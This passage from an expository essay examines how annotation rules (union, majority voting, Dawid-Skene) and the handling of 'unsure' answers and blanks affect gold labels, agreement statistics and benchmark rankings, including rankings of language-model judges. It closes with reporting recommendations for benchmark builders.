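The most direct test comes from *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski, 2013), which used four image analysis tasks. Annotators marked objects in natural images, fissures in aerial photographs, landslides in satellite images and blood vessels in medical scans. Each pixel gets a yes-or-no label, so the same combining rules apply.

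Lampert and colleagues ranked detection programs against several gold standards made from the same annotations. One contained every pixel any annotator had marked. Others required half or three quarters of the annotators to agree. Another came from STAPLE, which estimates each annotator's hit and correct-rejection rates much as the Dawid-Skene model does.

Lampert and colleagues found that a program's rank was "highly dependent" on how they formed the gold standard. Requiring a consensus kept the more obvious features, which made the programs look better than they were. STAPLE's results seemed close to the average of the scores against individual annotators, but tended to get worse when annotators were few or differed widely. Lampert and colleagues concluded that, for some of the datasets, no single gold standard could support a confident ranking.

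Rankings were more stable when people graded the systems' answers directly. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) compared majority voting with the Dawid-Skene model and with a version that keeps the model's probabilities as partial credit. On MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots, all three methods ranked six language models in the same order, but the gaps between the models changed. Claude-v1 led Vicuna-13B by 0.27 under majority voting and by 0.16 with partial credit.

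In a set of 39 medical summaries, five of six systems changed rank when partial credit replaced majority voting. Each system had only four to eight summaries. Only two people graded the summaries, so there was no majority for the 31% on which they disagreed. These rank changes are therefore weak evidence about larger benchmarks.

Bonagiri and colleagues also simulated annotators who were too lenient. With 40% lenient annotators, the squared error in the systems' scores was more than twice as large under majority voting as under the Dawid-Skene model. Ranking accuracy was almost the same, at 99.5% under majority voting and 99.7% under Dawid-Skene, probably because a lenient grader raises every system's grades. But when an expansive annotator helps write the gold labels, the extra labels favour systems that give many labels over those that give few. The stable rankings on MT-Bench are therefore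 weak evidence that rankings on a multi-label benchmark would be stable.

### What would settle the choice

No rule is best for every purpose, so a benchmark's builders need to state what the labels are for. The union suits a system that should find every emotion some viewer might see, as long as each clip has the same number of annotators, because each extra annotator can add labels. If each annotator independently adds a certain label wrongly to 10% of clips, the union of three annotators' labels has that error on 27% of clips, and the union of ten has it on 65%. Majority voting suits a system that should report what most viewers see, and the intersection suits a collection of clear examples. To estimate how common sadness is, averaging the probabilities works better than counting the clips that pass a cut-off.

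Choosing labels without considering how they will be used can lead developers to pick the wrong system. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) had five commercial language models rate whether texts were toxic, and compared the results with human ratings. They judged the models' performance by the intended use, such as deciding which texts to block or estimating how many are toxic. The usual method combines the human ratings into one gold label per text and picks the model that agrees with it most often. The model chosen this way performed 34% worse than the one they chose by allowing for texts with more than one reasonable rating.

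Once the use is clear, experts can label a random sample of the disputed clips. They need to use the benchmark's definition of sadness, including how much sadness is enough for the label. Otherwise, they will agree with the annotators who share their own labelling style, whether expansive or parsimonious. Comparing the experts' labels with those produced by majority voting, the Dawid-Skene model and other rules can then show which rule comes closest to the intended labels.

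Reporting scores under more than one rule requires no new labels. Guo and colleagues could score Gemini and Qwen three times, counting an emotion as correct if it received at least one vote, at least two votes, or all three. If the same model led each time, the rule would not affect which model users should choose. If Qwen led with one vote and Gemini with two or three, the ranking would depend on how many labels a user wants, which a single F1 score would not show.

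## Should annotators be allowed to abstain?

On the third film clip, E chose "sadness, fear", P chose "sadness", and C abstained by answering "unsure". Without that option, C would probably have chosen "neutral", and the dataset would then wrongly record that C had judged the clip to show no emotion.

Whether annotators should be allowed to abstain depends on how good their guesses would be and on what the dataset's builders do with abstentions. Builders often store abstentions the same way as answers that mean something else.

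### Five records that look alike

A zero in the "sadness" column can stand for any of five things:

| Record | What the annotator did | What it tells a user about sadness |
|---|---|---|
| Negative judgment | Considered sadness and rejected it | The annotator thinks it is absent |
| "Neutral" | Judged that the clip shows no particular emotion | The annotator thinks it is absent, along with every other emotion |
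| "Unsure" | Looked at the clip and could not judge | Nothing directly, but the clip may be a hard one |
| Blank | Entered nothing, for an unknown reason | Nothing, unless someone finds out why |
| Never shown | Did not get the clip | Nothing |

Suppose a project has 15 annotators and shows a clip to ten of them. Four choose "sadness", two reject it, one says "neutral", two answer "unsure" and one leaves the answer blank. Among the seven who made a judgment, 57% saw sadness. If the dataset stores "unsure" and the blank as zeros, the share falls to 40%. If it also stores zeros for the five people who never saw the clip, the share falls to 27%. Majority voting would keep the label in the first case and drop it in the other two.

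Civil Comments, a collection of online comments rated for toxicity, merges "not toxic" judgments with abstentions. Guerdan and colleagues could recover only three answers from the published data: "very toxic", "toxic", and a combined "not toxic or hard to say". They therefore had to assume what share of raters in the combined group would also have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable answer. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters accepted that label.

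Under the assumption that nobody in the combined group would accept the toxic label, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same decisions as the human raters on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. Under the assumption that 40% would, the figures were 42% and 100%. They change so much because, at 40%, a comment reaches the 50% threshold if only one rater in six called it toxic. The published data can't show which assumption is closer to the truth, or therefore which model is the better judge.

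EmoS keeps "unsure" as a separate answer in its raw records, so that someone can re-examine those clips later. But the benchmark calculates vote shares over 29 categories, which appear to be the 28 emotions plus "unsure", and always divides by three. On a clip like the third one, "sadness" would get a share of 2/3, although everyone who made a judgment chose it. Guo and colleagues also leave out "unsure" clips when they report how common each basic emotion is, so those percentages cover only clips with a settled label.

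### The case for abstention

If an annotator has no idea about 10% of the items in a yes-or-no task, forcing them to choose puts wrong labels on about 5% of all the items. Nobody can tell the guesses from considered answers afterwards. An "unsure" option keeps these guesses out of the dataset and shows which items need more annotators, more context or an expert.

Annotators seem to use the option to abstain more often when an item is ambiguous. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026), 480 people labelled images of digits by answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. Some images were handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and others were artificial blends of two digits. On average, 14% of an image's annotators were unsure about at least one digit for the handwritten images, compared with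 42% for the blends.

Asking about each digit separately also makes abstentions more informative. An annotator can say that an image is certainly not a 3 but may be a 4 or a 9, whereas a single "unsure" for the whole image wouldn't record which digits the annotator had ruled out.

The researchers still had to decide how much an "unsure" should count. In one version of their soft labels it counted as much as a "yes", and in the other half as much. If someone answers "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9, the first version gives the two digits 50% each and the second gives them 67% and 33%. The choice made little difference here. In six comparisons on images where people's answers varied, halving the weight changed the trained models' accuracy against the original labels by less than two percentage points, raising it in four and lowering it in two.

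### The case against

Some annotators abstain far more often than others. In GoEmotions, raters could mark a text "very unclear" instead of choosing emotions, and they did so in 3,411 of 211,225 annotations (1.6%). But among raters with at least 100 annotations, Öhman and colleagues found rates from 0 to about 12.6%. These are raw rates, so some raters may have had more confusing texts. Comparing each rater with others on the same texts, as the researchers did for the number of labels, would show how much of the range comes from raters' habits.

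Guo and colleagues interpret frequent use of "neutral" and "unsure" as a way of avoiding mistakes. Annotators can also choose "unsure" to avoid work, since it is often the quickest answer. Pavlovic and colleagues cite survey research which found that offering the option does not encourage careless answers. They also excluded anyone who failed one of three checks on clear digits, and such checks can catch people who abstain on easy items. However, they deliberately gave annotators no examples of properly labelled uncertainty, because examples might have biased the answers. Each annotator therefore has to decide how much doubt justifies "unsure", so differences in style can affect those labels too.

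Abstention also costs money. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) points out that a project has to pay for "unsure" answers if it wants honest ones, so the same budget buys fewer labels.

The most serious objection to abstention is that it leaves the hardest items without labels, even though uncertain guesses can be useful. Suppose annotators who would rather abstain on a yes-or-no question are still right 60% of the time when they have to answer. If their errors are independent, the majority of five such guesses is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 15 is right 79% of the time. Abstention discards this information, unless the guesses are right only half the time and so contain none.

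### The annotator who left most of a novel blank

In the Hemingway dataset, the second annotator labelled only 184 of the 1,677 passages, so measured agreement depended heavily on how blanks were counted. Öhman and Koufakou measured the two annotators' agreement by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the eight emotions. It was 0.08 when they treated a blank as a judgment that no emotion was present, and 0.39 when they included only the 184 labelled passages.

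We can infer almost nothing from the figure of 0.08 about how the two people read the novel, because the first annotator entered 3,294 labels and the second entered 200. Even if the first annotator had also chosen all 200 of those labels, an F1 score pooled across all emotions would have been only 2 × 200 ÷ (3,294 + 200) = 0.11. The actual pooled score was 0.09, which implies that about 154 of the 200 matched.

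The second annotator's choice of passages affects the 0.39 figure, so we can't treat 0.39 as the corrected figure. The first and third annotators, who both labelled most of the book, also agreed better on those 184 passages, with a macro-F1 of 0.49 compared with 0.38 on the whole novel. For whatever reason, the second annotator tended to label passages on which the other two agreed. Öhman and colleagues therefore warn that they can't use these data to separate the effect of the blanks from the effect of the selection.

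The second annotator's agreement with the first would have been about 0.31 on the whole novel if it had varied across the book in the same proportion as the third annotator's did. This is only a guess, because nobody knows how the second annotator would have labelled the other 1,493 passages.

It is also unclear why the annotator left blanks. Öhman and Koufakou say at one point that this annotator considered only about a tenth of the passages emotional, which would mean the blanks were judgments that a passage was not emotional. Elsewhere they treat the blanks as missing answers and attribute them to low engagement, noting that the annotators could have selected "no emotion" and that the labelled passages were not especially intense.

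An annotator who gave an answer can still appear to have left a blank. On one passage, the first annotator chose "anticipation" and "fear", while the third left the main slot empty and wrote "pessimism" in the column for other emotions. An analysis restricted to the eight listed emotions counts the third annotator as having seen neither anticipation nor fear.

For the soft labels, Öhman and Koufakou divided the number of annotators who chose each emotion by the number who had entered at least one label for the passage, so that the second annotator's blanks wouldn't lower every share. Read literally, though, the rule also excludes anyone who explicitly chose "no emotion", treating that judgment as a missing answer. If one person chose "fear" and another chose "no emotion", fear would get a share of 1 instead of 1/2.

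### How dropping hard items raises agreement

An invented example shows the selection effect. Two annotators decide whether each of 100 clips is sad, and they use both answers equally often. They agree on 95% of the 80 easy clips and 50% of the 20 hard ones, which is no better than chance. Overall they agree on 76 + 10 = 86 clips, so Cohen's kappa is (0.86 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.72. If both abstain on the hard clips, agreement on the rest is 95% and kappa rises to 0.90, although neither annotator has become better at the task.

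| What the annotators do with the 20 hard clips | Clips both answer | Kappa on those clips | Kappa with "unsure" as a third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Each abstains on a random half | 85 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Both abstain on all of them | 80 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

When "unsure" counts as a label, kappa also measures whether annotators agree about which clips are doubtful, so it rises to 0.94 when they abstain on the same clips but stays at 0.72 when they abstain on different ones. The last column is useful for deciding whether "unsure" marks a property of the clip, and the column before it for deciding how reliable the remaining labels are.

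Dropping the hard clips is defensible here, because labels that agree no better than chance would make poor gold labels. But it changes what the benchmark tests. Suppose outside evidence later establishes the right answers for all 100 clips. One system is right on 95% of the easy clips and 50% of the hard ones, and another is right on 92% and 75%. The first system leads by three points on the easy clips alone, but the second leads by 88.6% to 86% on the whole set.

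### Why the usual statistics don't solve the problem

Krippendorff's alpha and the Dawid-Skene model both accept missing labels, but they calculate their results from the labels that exist and don't correct for the missing ones. This is harmless when labels are missing for an unrelated reason, such as random assignment of clips to annotators, but misleading when annotators skip the items they find hard.

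Alpha weights each item by its number of labels, so a hard item's weight falls from five to two if three of its five annotators abstain. If four abstain, the item drops out of the calculation. Hard items therefore count for less as abstentions increase, which raises alpha.

The Dawid-Skene model favours annotators who skip hard clips over equally able ones who attempt them, because skipping lowers their estimated error rate. Suppose two annotators are each right on 95% of easy clips and 60% of hard ones. The first answers all 100 clips and is right on 88% of them. The second abstains on 15 of the 20 hard clips and is right on 93% of the remaining 85. If they disagree on a hard clip, a model using these rates gives the second annotator's label a 64% probability of being correct, when the true figure is 50%.

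Abstentions can also carry information that the model does not use. If annotators are unsure about 30% of sad clips and 5% of others, each "unsure" multiplies the odds of sadness by six. Adding an "unsure" column to each annotator's confusion matrix would let the model use this information without making "unsure" one of the possible true emotions. The extra column would not correct the underestimated error rates, because the model would still treat every clip within a class as equally hard.

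### When more than one answer is right

An annotator who says "unsure" may mean that the clip shows too little to judge, or that two answers fit equally well. In the second case, the annotator has enough information, but the form accepts only one answer.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may read "Cheesehead" as a friendly name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may recognise a slur from the Second World War. The question can also be vague about where to draw the line. The paper's "valid response set" contains every answer that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation, which here means both "yes" and "no".

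If a benchmark accepts only one of these answers, it underestimates systems that give the other. Guerdan and colleagues propose bounding the error. Suppose a system matches the gold label on 80 of 100 items, every gold label is defensible, and a check of a random sample suggests that 15 items have more than one right answer. The system's true score is then between 80% and 95%. If the builders know which 15 items these are, and the system missed six of them, the range narrows to between 80% and 86%.

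Accepting every valid answer has drawbacks too. If both answers to a yes-or-no question are valid, every system that answers gets the point, so the question doesn't help compare them. Someone also has to decide which interpretations are reasonable, and a lenient decision raises every score.

A project can find out which answers people consider valid by using response sets, which let raters mark every answer they find reasonable. Forced choice makes them pick one. Suppose that 50 of 100 raters think a text is clearly toxic and 50 think it clearly isn't. On a second text, 40 find only "toxic" reasonable, 20 find only "not toxic" reasonable, and 40 find both reasonable. When forced to choose, 30 of those last 40 pick "not toxic" and 10 pick "toxic". Both texts then get a 50–50 split, although 80% of raters would accept "toxic" for the second text, compared with 50% for the first. Guerdan and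 colleagues prove that, even without careless errors, nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices unless the form has an option for every combination, such as a "maybe" that means "both".

They also report that forced choice underestimates how common a property such as toxicity is. This is partly true by definition, because everyone who picks "toxic" also finds that label reasonable, while some who find it reasonable pick another. Counting everyone who finds the label reasonable gives the right figure for a company that wants to catch anything a reasonable person might call toxic, but too high a figure for one that wants to know what people would say if they had to decide.

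The effect on model judges is more troubling, because models and people may settle ambiguous cases differently. Suppose 30 of 100 texts could reasonably go either way, and people label all 30 "not toxic". One model treats the same 30 texts as ambiguous and labels the other 70 as people do, but it picks "toxic" for the 30, so it agrees with people on 70% of the texts. Another model picks "not toxic" for the 30 but mislabels 15 of the clear texts, so it agrees on 85%. Forced choice therefore scores the second model higher, even though only that model makes real mistakes. With response sets, the first model would match people on all 100 texts.

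Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested this with nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of their study of model judges. The judge they chose using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than the one they chose using response sets. The 34% loss in the earlier version came from toxicity ratings alone. Both figures are worst cases, and many benchmarks will lose less.

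Adding the missing option may also save money. In simulations for the earlier version, judges selected using one rating per item on a form that covered every combination were as good as those selected using three forced-choice ratings per item. The simulated raters found each combination of answers equally reasonable on average, so the saving would be smaller on a task with few ambiguous items.

### Does an "unsure" option improve labels?

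There is little direct evidence on this question. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) reports that in experiments by Zhong and colleagues (2015), the option improved label quality when a learning system chose which items to send to the crowd. The 2016 paper is theoretical and works out conditions under which the option reduces costs. Pavlovic and colleagues gave the option to all their annotators, so their data can't show what the same people would have done without it.

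A suitable experiment would randomly assign each annotator to one of three forms. The first would require an answer, the second would add an "unsure" option, and the third would add "unsure" but ask annotators who chose it for a best guess. All three groups would label the same clips, including some with answers established by outside evidence and a few very easy ones.

The best guesses would show how much information is lost when annotators abstain. If the guesses are no better than chance, a project can safely let people abstain. If they are right 60% of the time, the project should collect them and give them less weight. Comparing the first and last groups on clips that the last group marked "unsure" would show whether having the option to abstain makes people try less hard. Abstentions on the very easy clips would identify annotators who overuse the option.

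Until someone runs such an experiment, the safest choice for most benchmarks is to ask annotators who answer "unsure" for a guess as well. This records both the abstention and a label, and adds only one question on a minority of items. It works less well for descriptive tasks, because someone who has no opinion about whether a post is hateful has nothing to guess.

### What to report

A benchmark's builders should publish the five kinds of record under separate codes and report the share of "unsure" answers for each annotator and each item. If one annotator gives most of the "unsure" answers, the cause is probably that person's threshold for abstaining. If several annotators abstain on the same items, the items are probably hard or the guidelines incomplete.

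They should also report agreement both on all items with answers or best guesses and without the items on which anyone abstained, stating how many items each figure covers. In the invented example, an accurate report would be "kappa was 0.90 on 80 clips, and both annotators abstained on the other 20", rather than just "kappa was 0.90". They should report systems' scores both ways too, wherever the doubtful items have usable gold labels, because a system may lead only on the items that nobody found difficult.
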